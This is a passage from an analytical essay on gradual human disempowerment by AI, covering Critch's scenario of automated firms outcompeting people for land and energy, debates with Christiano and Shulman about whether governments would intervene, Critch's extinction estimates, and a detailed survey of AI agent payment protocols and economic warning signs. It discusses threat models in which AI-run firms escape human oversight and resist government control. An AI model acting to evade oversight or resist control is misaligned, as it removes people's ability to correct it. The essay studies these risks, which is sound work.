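Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would outcompete people who care about human lives and invest just as hard. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence will often be to copy the ruthless companies or buy into them, which makes them more common. He also cited a suggestion by the computer engineer Wei Dai that groups whose members share one goal coordinate better than groups with mixed goals. Christiano replied, as he had about the widget makers, that a company that gives up profit for a common aim loses to one that doesn't.

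People who buy shares in a ruthless company also need not become ruthless themselves. A pension fund can own part of a fast-growing mining firm and spend the dividends on retired teachers. Critch's mechanism works only if the company stops paying dividends, which depends on whether owners can still enforce their claims. The early advantage of neglecting people may also be smaller than the 60% bill suggests. While firms need workers, a state that let its people starve would lose its workforce, so neglect saves money only after machines have taken over most of the work, and output may have grown a great deal by then.

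### Land, energy and water

Automated firms that ignored people would do them little harm if the firms used nothing people needed. They would do harm if they needed the same resources, such as a field that could either feed a village or power a smelter, and could pay more for them or take them.

This could happen quickly. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so supplying all that energy would take about 2 million square kilometres, a little over 1% of the world's land. If energy use grew 25-fold, the solar farms would need about as much land as all of today's crops and pastures. If the economy doubled every 1.2 years and energy use grew in proportion, that 25-fold growth would take less than six years.

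Firms could delay the conflict by building in deserts or at sea, using nuclear power, or getting more out of each unit of energy, but not forever. If the economy grew 10,000-fold at today's energy use per dollar, it would need more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In a fast-growing economy, the contest for land could therefore start long before a cautious saver had lost half their share.

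Competition for land weakens the case that looking after people would be cheap. The cost of feeding people shrinks as a share of output only if food prices rise more slowly than output, and food takes land that the firms want. Leaving all farmland alone would mean giving up about a third of the world's land. The economy could afford that, but firms that expanded onto farmland would grow faster than those that didn't.

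The other resources in Critch's ending are not all equally at risk. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours, so people near a coast could replace a lost well if they had electricity. Oxygen is the least likely to run out. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes, and burning fossil fuels uses around 40 billion tonnes a year. Burning all the recoverable coal, oil and gas would use a few percent of the oxygen at most, and would wreck the climate long before the fuel ran out.

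Christiano expected serious harm to come mainly from conflict, either in a race for resources that nobody securely owns or in a war between blocs that save at different rates. He wanted more thought about the treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange.

### Whether governments would step in

Shulman argued in the same discussion that a few powerful states would act before things went that far. In 2021 the United States produced more than $20 trillion, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. He compared these figures with a world total of $130 trillion, which seems to be adjusted for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates the total was about $97 trillion, so these states produced more than half of it. AI and computing were even more concentrated.

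These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and have so far avoided nuclear war with one another. Like Davidson, Shulman expected truthful AI advisers to warn leaders of a coming catastrophe. The advisers would also help them suppress companies that tried to overthrow the state. The leading powers are few enough to bargain with one another, and rich enough to accept a large cost and stay ahead of everyone else. Leaders would treat the danger more like nuclear war, which would kill them personally, than like climate change, which mostly harms other people later.

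Shulman's one exception was that a handful of governments would no longer be enough if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the great powers could stop them. He also accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

Another participant objected that an honest adviser can be wrong. Leaders might see their AI do well in other fields, trust it with military strategy and follow sincere but bad advice into a war. Shulman replied that a system powerful enough to run a war should also be able to forecast such a disaster. That may be true of some risks, but a slow loss of control over thousands of companies involves no single event to forecast.

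*Rival jurisdictions.* Governments compete too, as they do in version 1c. The worldwide average corporate tax rate fell from around 40% in 1980 to under 25%, partly because countries wanted to attract companies. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum in 2021, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that didn't join. A small haven for automated firms would be exposed to this kind of pressure, but a great power that hosted them would not.

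*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay defending Kulveit and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt that rules in general would work. A law requiring people to approve key decisions would be expensive, and every country would have a reason to relax it. Companies could get round it by hiring people to sign off. Approval would also mean little if the people giving it didn't understand the decisions and expected to lose their jobs for slowing things down.

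A government may hesitate to close companies that feed its citizens. In 2008, governments rescued large banks partly because their collapse would have hurt millions of customers. But a government that can't close a firm may still be able to take it over and keep it running, as the United States did with its railways from 1917 to 1920. In Critch's scenario, governments seem to face a choice between surrender and civil war because the companies would resist a takeover, which again raises the question of whether their AI is aligned. The government's position is strongest early on, while the firms still buy chips from outside, need workers or use the public grid.

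Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its people. According to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, nearly half of government revenue in developed countries comes from taxes on labour. Owners of capital can defer their income, move it abroad, and claim deductions. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect governments to rely mainly on taxing consumption once wages have dwindled, and mainly on taxing capital if AI systems come to dominate the economy. In the second case, the government would depend for revenue on the automated firms it was supposed to control.

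A tax on what AI systems earn beyond their running costs, which Davidson suggests, is technically feasible even at the rate of over 50% he mentions in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but a government would need a reason to impose it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* gives less weight to governments' need for people's taxes, since people who pay little tax already vote, than to their need for workers and fear of rebellion. Automation could remove both of these reasons to serve the public.

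The essay discusses a response from the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects "checks and balances forever". He argues that AI systems in China and America are unlikely to conspire with each other, just as the world's rich don't. He adds that society could already crush any single person but rarely does. The essay replies that the scenario doesn't require a conspiracy. Checks and balances among people protect people but have never given monkeys any power, and rivalry among AI systems might do as little for humans.

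Whether people could stop it also depends on timing. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that stories of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose power. A slow loss gives people time to interrupt the progress through strikes, elections or new laws. The opposing worry is that people may lose the ability to act long before they suffer. The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, thought an irreversible loss of control through economic competition or psychological manipulation could be one to five years away, and extinction 10 to 20 years away. If he is right about the gap, the harm that would persuade governments to act would come after control had already been lost.

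### Critch's probabilities

In a 2021 reply to Shulman, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would compete to give up control over their technology until everyone died. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates were well below those he had made about three years earlier, because AI researchers had become more willing to discuss such dangers and governments were pressing to regulate technology companies.

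His later estimate of the chance of human extinction is much higher, at 85%. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, posted in October 2024, he attributed about 35% to losing control of one of the first human-level AI systems. He attributed the other 50% to what he calls industrial dehumanisation, in which gradual automation produces a set of industries that can sustain an economy without people, and people die out through pollution, resource depletion or war. He placed most of that 50% in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

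He counts the two dangers separately, so the full 50% falls within the 65% of cases in which people survive the first systems. That leaves 15%, so by his estimates survivors would have about a one-in-four chance of avoiding the slower process. He also thought it 80% likely that developers would build human-level AI before the end of 2029.

The 50% rests largely on Critch's expectation that 1% to 10% of humanity will tolerate an economy that does away with human beings, and will gain power as that economy grows. Some would care only about their own goals or their own group, and others would see AI as humanity's rightful successor. This could happen even if their AI systems were perfectly obedient. Critch bases his estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which lead him to think that more than 1% of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10%, are content to see AI replace humanity.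 Impressions from conversations are weak evidence about a whole profession, and AI developers are a poor sample of the world's population.

A minority of this size would also need time to become dominant. Suppose it starts with 5% of the world's wealth and reinvests everything at Binder's rate of 0.80, with no taxes. If everyone else reinvested half of their income, the minority would own more than the rest of the world after about seven years. If everyone else reinvested 95%, it would take about 74 years. Critch's forecast therefore holds only if most people spend a large share of their income or the minority gains power in some way other than saving.

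Another reader of the post argued that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power, so the main obstacle would be agreeing that the danger was real. AI could help them agree, and by Critch's own account they would have years to use it.

Critch proposes that people act as an interest group and permanently protect the industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. He has co-founded a healthcare company, so he has a commercial interest in this view. He chose healthcare partly because patients are its final customers and still have some influence over it. When a reader asked how people could keep regulators on their side without economic, political or military power, he said he had no model for that, because people must keep some of that power to survive.

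## How AI agents pay each other

Automated firms can't trade with each other unless their software can pay. In Critch's scenario, companies switch from slow banks to digital currencies. Since 2025, technology companies, card networks and a cryptocurrency exchange have published *payment protocols* for real AI agents. These are rules for requesting, authorising and settling payments between programs.

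### Why ordinary payments suit agents badly

Someone who buys shoes online types a card number into a form and copies a code from their phone. These steps check that a particular person is present. An agent can fill in the form, but it then holds the card number, and anyone who tricks the agent may be able to steal the number. Many online services also make each customer open an account, confirm an identity and store a secret key, which is a lot of setup for a program that needs one answer from a database.

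Very small payments are even harder. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, puts the minimum fee on a card payment at about 30 cents. That hardly matters for a $90 pair of shoes, but it is 300 times the price of a database query that costs a tenth of a cent. In 1997, engineers reserved a status code, 402 "Payment Required", in HTTP, the rules browsers and servers use to exchange pages. Visa explains that fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, so websites turned to advertising and the code went unused.

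Visa separates *macro commerce*, where an agent books a flight or renews a subscription for somebody, from *micro commerce*, where one program pays another for data or computing. Cards work well for purchases like flights once the seller has some proof that the customer agreed, but the card fee would use up a micro payment. Agents can also use ordinary accounts that a company opens for them. Andon Labs gave a company credit card to Luna, the agent that runs its San Francisco shop, and an automated steelworks could similarly buy ore by bank transfer.

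*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides an agent's purchase into intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment. The protocols focus on different stages, so a single purchase can use more than one protocol.

### x402: paying for a web request

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, released x402 on 6 May 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, according to API Evangelist's *x402*. The protocol takes its name from the unused status code. A purchase works like this:

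1. A program asks a server for something, such as the current price of copper.
2. The server answers with status 402 and the terms it accepts, including the price, the currency and the address to pay.
3. The program signs an authorisation to transfer that amount to that address, and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server checks the authorisation, usually through a *facilitator*, a company that deals with the blockchain for it.
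5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
6. The server sends the copper price and a receipt.

The project announced version 2 in December 2025. According to x402, this version moved all the payment data into the headers, the labelled lines that accompany a web request. The 402 response can now carry other content, such as a page for a human reader.

Agents nearly always pay in a *stablecoin*, a blockchain token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigators TRM Labs, reports that 99.6% of the value x402 has moved was in USDC, a stablecoin from the US company Circle. The agent signs the payment with a secret key in its *wallet*. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the key. The facilitator pays the network's fee, so the agent needs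 no other currency.

Once a person has put money into a wallet and let a program sign for it, nobody has to approve each x402 payment. The money stays in the wallet until the transfer goes through. According to the documentation of Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company that supports x402, the facilitator never holds it. Circle holds the dollars behind the USDC tokens. Under its contract with Circle, Coinbase receives all the income from reserves behind USDC on its own platform and half of the rest. This brought Coinbase about $307 million in the third quarter of 2026, a little over a quarter of its net revenue, according to BTC-ECHO's *Stablecoins statt Netflix-Abo?*.

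Each payment leaves a permanent public record of the amount, the time and the two addresses. The record doesn't show what the program bought. It also doesn't show that the program used x402, because the web request happens off the blockchain and, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the payment looks like any other signed USDC transfer.

One agent can therefore pay another without a person operating either one. A program could sell copper forecasts for USDC and spend its earnings on computing power without opening a bank account. Someone would have to write and start the program, but x402 does not check whether that person is still alive.

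The basic version has no refunds. A buyer can pay and receive nothing, or a seller can deliver and never get the money. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes holding the payment in escrow until the goods arrive. Coinbase already offers escrow for ordinary shops on Base, a blockchain it built. In August 2026, shops collected 168,413 payments this way and refunded 70, according to *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), a study by the blockchain data company Bitquery.

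### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, to prove that a person agreed to a purchase. It sets the format for *mandates*, signed records of what a person has allowed an agent to buy, but doesn't move money itself. More than 60 firms backed AP2's launch in 2025, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

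AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two mandates. The *Checkout Mandate* shows the shop that the agent may buy specific goods, and the *Payment Mandate* shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. The 2025 version had three mandates, for the person's intention, the basket and the payment.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her running shoes and stays to approve the purchase. The agent finds a pair for $90, and the shop sends it a signed copy of the basket. The agent then drafts both mandates and sends them to what AP2 calls a "trusted surface", such as a screen on her phone. This surface must run ordinary code with no language model, so that the agent can't change what she sees. She signs, and the agent exchanges the Payment Mandate for a payment credential. It then gives the shop the credential and the Checkout Mandate. The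 shop checks the basket against its own copy using a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document. The shop and its payment processor send back signed receipts.

If she won't be there, she signs *open* mandates in advance. Eco, a payments company, explains that these contain limits, such as which shops and items she accepts, instead of a finished basket. They also contain the agent's public key, so another program can't use them. Once the agent has found suitable shoes, it signs the final mandates and sends them with hers. The shop and the payment companies check every limit with ordinary code rather than a language model, which somebody might persuade to overlook one. The agent can't present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected, which stops it from buying five pairs with permission for one.

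A person therefore has to approve either the purchase or its limits. How much this constrains an agent depends on the limits. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, but it doesn't require this, so a manager could sign a mandate that lets an agent spend $1 million with any industrial supplier until the end of the year. The manager would then have decided very little about the purchases themselves.

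Under AP2, the buyer's bank, card company or wallet keeps the money until the payment. The mandates and receipts record what the buyer allowed and what the shop sold in far more detail than a blockchain entry, but only the companies involved and the agent have copies. An AI agent can act as the shop, so two agents can trade, but the buying agent's authority must come from a person's signature or from an agent provider that the other side has chosen to trust. The current specification doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

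AP2 works with any form of payment, including stablecoins. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) examines a gap this leaves. A wallet's signature can move the money without referring to the mandate, so a shop that checks only whether the money arrived would not learn what the buyer had allowed.

AP2 covers only authorisation, so Google and the e-commerce company Shopify launched the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026 to cover the rest of the shopping process, such as browsing and checkout, according to First Pier's *Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)*. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins, are developing AP2 further.

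### OpenAI, Stripe and the card networks

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now also credits Meta as a creator. It lets an assistant such as ChatGPT buy from a shop through the shop's existing payment system. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, after the buyer has chosen something in ChatGPT, OpenAI prepares a single-use request with a maximum amount and an expiry date. The shop's payment processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the shop so it can charge the buyer. The shop handles the payment like any other order and remains the legal seller.

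OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the first product built on ACP, in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it, according to Eco. Companies have kept developing the protocol, and the latest version Stripe lists is dated 17 April 2026.

In November 2026 OpenAI added a wallet to ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. The buyer approves each purchase with a face scan or fingerprint, and the card network creates a substitute card number for it, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex* reports that only US customers on the Pro plan can use the wallet so far. OpenAI plans to let people set spending limits instead of approving each purchase, which would bring the wallet closer to AP2's open mandates.

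The card networks also need to know which programs they are dealing with. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, agents sign their messages so that a shop can tell a recognised agent from an unknown bot. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online comparison, notes that this identifies the agent but doesn't show what its user wanted. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is meant to help show that. The founder of t54, a start-up in Mastercard's programme, describes Verifiable Intent in COINTURK's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı* as the basis for the agent payments his company checks.

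With a card, the money stays with a bank or card issuer that knows the account holder, and the bank and the shop both keep records. An agent can't get a card unless a person or company opens the account, so somebody is always behind the payment, at least on paper. It is less clear who pays for a mistake. Visa concedes that if an agent buys the wrong thing, the user, the platform, the company that built the model or the shop could be to blame, and that there are few legal precedents. The rules for reversing card payments also assume one clear order, not thousands of purchases an hour through a chain of agents.

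### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol in March 2026 with more than 100 services. An agent can open a *session*, authorise a spending limit once and then pay in tiny amounts as it uses a service. The blockchain doesn't need a separate entry for each payment, according to Dune, a data company that sells queries this way. Visa contributed to the protocol and wrote a version for cards.

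A person or company gives the agent money or a card, and after that nobody needs to approve individual payments. As in x402, two agents could trade using stablecoins with no person behind either, but the card version still needs an account holder. The public record is less detailed than in x402 because one blockchain entry can cover a whole session. Visa counted roughly 115,000 payments totaling about $25,000 in the first few weeks.

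Engineers are also trying to standardise the 402 status code. *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which sets many internet standards, would give 402 a general meaning that any payment method could use. The draft expires in March 2027 unless its authors renew it.

### How many payments, and how large

The blockchain makes x402 the easiest of these systems to measure from outside. Five counts give very different totals.

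| Who counted | What they covered | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, with the data firm Artemis | x402 to 21 April 2026, without identified tests and self-dealing | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Keyrock, an investment firm, cited by OpenZeppelin | Agents' blockchain payments, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million |
| City University of Hong Kong and others | x402 on Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
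| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| The tracking site x402scan, cited by BTC-ECHO | x402 from its launch to early November 2026 | 236 million | $56.5 million |

The average payment in these counts is between 14 and 41 cents, but a few large payments raise the average. The median on Base in August 2026 was about 0.6 cents, according to Bitquery. Visa writes that the average x402 payment is a fraction of a cent, which fits Bitquery's median, but Visa's own totals give an average of 14 cents. The network fee on Base, which a facilitator pays, equals about a fifth of a typical payment, so the system is cheap only compared with cards.

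The analysis firm Chainalysis found that model inference, meaning answers from an AI model, was the largest category of purchase, followed by data and search services. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gives example prices of 2 cents for a model's answer and 8 cents for a piece of code. Most of these purchases are inputs to other tasks, so economists would usually count them as intermediate demand.

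Bitquery's headline figure of $2.6 billion for August includes everything that used the same kind of signed transfer. About 88% of that passed through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains and is unrelated to agents.

Activity has also fallen. x402scan recorded about 3 million payments in the 30 days before BTC-ECHO's report in early November 2026, compared with 64 million on Base alone in November 2025. Most of the payments in that earlier peak were not real trade.

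### Real purchases, tests and self-dealing

Anyone can pay themselves repeatedly on x402 at almost no cost. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, tried to find out how much of the total comes from such payments. They traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the sellers sent it afterwards, then sorted the 136.7 million payments on Base into three groups.

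| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or round a loop that nothing leaves | 21% | 54% |
| To another wallet in a linked group, with some money leaving the group | 64% | 17% |
| To an address outside any group they could identify | 15% | 29% |

The largest case in the first row was three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. In the second row, an operator called lnpay gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own address, and 98% of the money then returned to the wallet that had funded them. This cost lnpay about $6,900.

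Ling and colleagues don't claim that all the payments in the second row are fake. A company that runs wallets for its customers could use such payments to keep track of real work, as a shop might move money between its own tills. But nobody outside the group is buying anything, so the payments aren't evidence of trade between independent agents.

Some operators had reasons to inflate the number of payments, because public rankings list services by payment count and the promoters of some tokens advertise high activity. Facilitators paid the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at only about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. When the largest facilitator started charging a fee on 1 January 2026, the number of payments fell sharply, though some of the biggest campaigns were also ending that month.

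Speculation also added to x402's activity. Its first surge, in October 2025, followed the launch of PING, a token that people could mint by making x402 payments. Hodge also found that much of the activity in late 2025 looked like people minting meme tokens, which appeal mainly because they might be resold at a higher price.

Ling and colleagues could only narrow the value of genuine trade on Base to between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is what services listed in Coinbase's directory received from buyers with no visible link to them. The higher figure includes all trade the researchers couldn't prove was fictitious. The directory listed 25,163 services on Base, but they used just 811 payment addresses, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more.

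Hodge tried to estimate how much of the spending came from AI agents, since ordinary scripts can also make x402 payments. He removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten customers, which left $25.6 million. A generous test counted payers as agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied from one purchase to the next. By that test, agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $1.9 million. A stricter test, which also required months of activity and either a public registration or more than one seller, left 0.6%, or about $154,000. He admits that both tests may miss agents that buy one service repeatedly at the same price.

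Other investigators have also cut the headline figures heavily. Blockport's *AI Agent Payments Far Smaller Than Reported; Rails Gain Momentum* reports that Noah Levine of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz compared a published figure of $24 million for agents' payments over 30 days with a raw total of about $3 million, which fell to $1.6 million without self-dealing. Bitquery found that two repeating relationships accounted for 83% of the payments it attributed to agents in 2026. In one, a wallet on Base bought from the same seller about three times a second for 52 days.

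The same caution applies to newer totals. The XRP Ledger, another blockchain, had passed 10 million x402 payments by October 2026, according to CoinGape's *XRP Ledger Sets Milestone*, but at the prices the article gives, those payments were worth only about $20,000 in total. t54, the start-up that works with Mastercard, announced the milestone. Ling and colleagues had placed t54 among the largest groups of linked wallets on Base, and fewer than 1% of that group's 29.5 million payments went to anyone outside it.

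Most people who try selling to agents soon give up, but a small group seems to have found steady customers, although some of those customers may be the sellers' own wallets. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base earned only $2.50 in August 2026, and that fewer than 6% of July's sellers received any payment in August. But about three-quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers with at least ten payments in July were still trading a month later, as were 97% of the 95 sellers with at least 1,000.

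### Next to ordinary payments

Alain AI Lab's *The 15 Trillion Dollar AI Agent Economy Cannot Function Without Crypto* (2026) reports that Visa handles about $14.5 trillion a year, which is about $460,000 a second. At that rate, Visa would need less than two minutes to handle all the money that Hodge traced through x402 over 16 months, and between a third of a second and about four seconds to handle the part he could attribute to agents.

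Purchases that agents make for people through ordinary shops are probably much larger. Cointelegraph cites a Juniper Research estimate that agents will handle about $8 billion of purchases in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in 2030. The consultancy McKinsey expects agents to be involved in $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer purchases by 2030 (Adebayo, 2026, *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?*). These forecasts depend heavily on what counts as an agent's purchase, and the purchases wouldn't necessarily be trade between automated firms, since an agent that buys a family's groceries, for example, works for a human customer.

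### How close this is to Critch's digital currencies

Programs can now pay each other in a digital currency without a bank approving each payment, as the companies do in Critch's story. People also increasingly set up wallets to make such payments. The median time between putting money into a wallet and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. Coinbase gave x402 away and earns money when people hold USDC. This resembles version 1d of the story, in which a company gives away bargaining software to promote its new currency.

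Agents use stablecoins mainly because card fees are too high for tiny purchases, not because banks are slow. The existing payment companies are helping to build the alternative. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google belong to the foundation that oversees x402, along with Coinbase and Circle. This is closer to version 1c, in which the banks automate themselves and keep the companies as customers.

USDC also depends on human money. Circle keeps the reserves in bank accounts and short-term US government debt, and it can freeze the tokens in any wallet. In August 2022 it froze wallets linked to Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of payments, after the US Treasury sanctioned the service. A government order could likewise cut an automated firm off from its USDC. The firm could switch to a currency with no issuer, such as Bitcoin, but it would still need dollars for suppliers and tax offices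 that accept nothing else. A commercially closed group would need far fewer dollars because it would buy hardly anything from outsiders, and its members could pay each other in any token they all accepted.

In Critch's story, governments lose track of the companies when the payments leave human currencies. So far, moving to a blockchain has made agents' payments easier to see, since anyone can read every x402 payment on Base. But auditors could have a complete record of payments and still not know who was trading or why. Ling and colleagues had the complete record, and their highest estimate of genuine trade was still more than 100 times their lowest. Hodge adds that registering as the owner of an agent's wallet is voluntary and most people haven't done it, and that the payments are too small to trigger the usual checks for large transfers.

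The largest difference is in who trades with whom. In a production web, most firms would be both buyers and sellers. On Base, Ling and colleagues mostly found wallets that each paid a single central seller. Money almost never flowed both ways between a pair of addresses, and the largest sellers shared hardly any customers. Some money did move in loops, but mostly because one operator was paying itself, and those loops involved no production.

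## What the warning signs would be

The volume of trade between firms is a warning sign that is easy to misread, because ordinary firms also trade heavily with one another. Unlike the wallets that pay each other in loops on Base, ordinary firms make nearly everything people use.

### Firms already sell mostly to firms

*Gross output* adds up everything that producers sell, including goods that other producers use up. In the second quarter of 2026, private industries in the United States had a gross output of $50.1 trillion a year, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* (2026). The St. Louis Fed puts government's at $6.1 trillion, for a total of about $56.2 trillion. GDP, which leaves out intermediate purchases, was a little over $32.5 trillion. Producers spent the difference, roughly $23.6 trillion, on inputs. Households spent less in total, about $22.0 trillion, according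 to the St. Louis Fed's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026).

A large share of sales between firms doesn't mean that people are missing out. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread to a family for $4. Gross output is $7 and GDP is $4, so nearly half of all sales are between firms, yet the whole chain exists to feed the family. If the baker starts milling the flour, gross output falls to $5 and the family eats the same bread.

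Mark Skousen, an economist who campaigns for wider use of gross output, thinks even the official figure of $56.2 trillion is too low, because it counts only a shop's margin. When a shop buys a coat for $60 and sells it for $100, the sale adds $40. Skousen (2026), in *Business is Back*, counts the full price, which raises the total to $67.9 trillion, and concludes that business spending is almost twice consumer spending. The Associated Press's Wiseman (2026), in *US economy expanded at sluggish 1.5% pace in second quarter*, writes that consumer spending is about 70% of economic activity. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they use different totals. Household spending is about 68% of GDP, 39% of official gross output and 32% of Skousen's total.

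Trade between firms has also been growing faster than the rest of the economy. Gross output rose at an annual rate of 5.0% after inflation in the second quarter, against 2.2% for GDP, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Skousen's measure of business spending, which includes investment, rose 13.8%, while consumer spending rose 3.8%. He takes this as a sign that the whole economy is about to grow faster. Imports also widened the gap between gross output and GDP, because gross output includes the cost of imported parts and GDP subtracts it. A single quarter is weak evidence, and consumers were buying more too.

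A closed economy of automated firms might not raise the ratio of gross output to GDP. If the firms mostly bought long-lasting machines from one another, statisticians would record those purchases as investment, which is part of GDP. A useful warning sign therefore has to show who ends up with the goods.

### Where automated firms' sales go

The most direct sign would be the share of automated firms' sales that goes to other automated firms. No statistical agency collects this figure. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis classifies producers by what they make and doesn't record whether people or software run them. Belgium comes closer, because its value-added tax returns list almost every sale from one Belgian firm to another. A country with such records could calculate the share if it also had a register of automated firms. It would have to decide whether to include shops like Luna's, which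 has an AI manager and human attendants.

Automated firms could make a high share of their sales to one another without harm. An automated mill that sells all its flour to an automated bakery still helps feed people. It would be more worrying if the firms' sales to one another doubled several times while their sales to households and governments stayed flat. The AI industry is the nearest existing case. Its firms finance many of their own customers, but they still need outsiders to pay for most of what they buy.

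### Payments that nobody approved

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking "the scale of unsupervised AI spending", meaning money that AI systems spend without a person checking. One version of this measure would count agents' payments that no mandate covers. Nobody collects this data. The companies involved keep AP2 mandates private, and an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain whether or not a person set limits for it. Hodge's estimates of agents' spending through x402 suggest that any unsupervised spending there is small.

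A warning sign would be many program-run wallets that stopped receiving deposits from people, paid their bills from what they earned, and began buying physical goods such as motors, ore or warehouse space. Most payments that programs make without a person's approval would mean very little, because a person still supplies the money, as when a developer puts $20 in a wallet and lets a program buy weather data. Investigators can already trace deposits on a public blockchain, though they would often struggle to tell a person's wallet from a program's.

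### Labour's share and households' share

Workers' share of national income is the best measured of the signs, and it is at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put it at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026 in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports 53.0% for the third quarter and also calls it the lowest since the series began in 1947, so BLS has presumably revised the second-quarter figure upwards. The average for this decade is about 55.6%, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*, a summary of a Fortune article.

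Workers' measured share of income depends on what statisticians include. The BLS measure covers businesses outside farming and counts part of what the self-employed earn as pay. A measure that covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

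AI is one of several possible causes. In Fortune, the economist Raymond Robertson points to automation and a shift of income towards capital. But BLS's measure of workers' share was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century, and most of the fall since then happened before AI agents existed. Economists have also blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

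Household consumption has not fallen along with labour's share. It was about 68% of GDP in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Households are evidently paying for part of their spending with dividends, benefits, savings or loans, so they still receive most of what the economy produces, even if the gains go mainly to people who own shares. A low consumption share wouldn't be alarming by itself. It is around 40% in China because the country invests so much, yet Chinese households have become far richer over the past few decades.

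The two shares would be more worrying if they fell together for many years and household consumption per person stopped growing, because investment would be rising without benefiting people. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring an "AI share of GDP", separate from labour and capital, but nobody publishes one. Statisticians would first have to agree on how to divide a firm's income between a program and the computer it runs on.

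### Industries that serve machines

In Binder's calculation, construction, machinery, metals and electronics dominate an economy that grows by copying its own factories. The government already publishes output by industry, so economists could watch for a shift toward these sectors without collecting new data.

Investment is growing quickly. GDP rose at a rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists investment first among the causes. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics expects growth to depend increasingly on a spending boom "driven by AI, defense, and a supportive inventory cycle" (RTTNews, *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3*, 2026).

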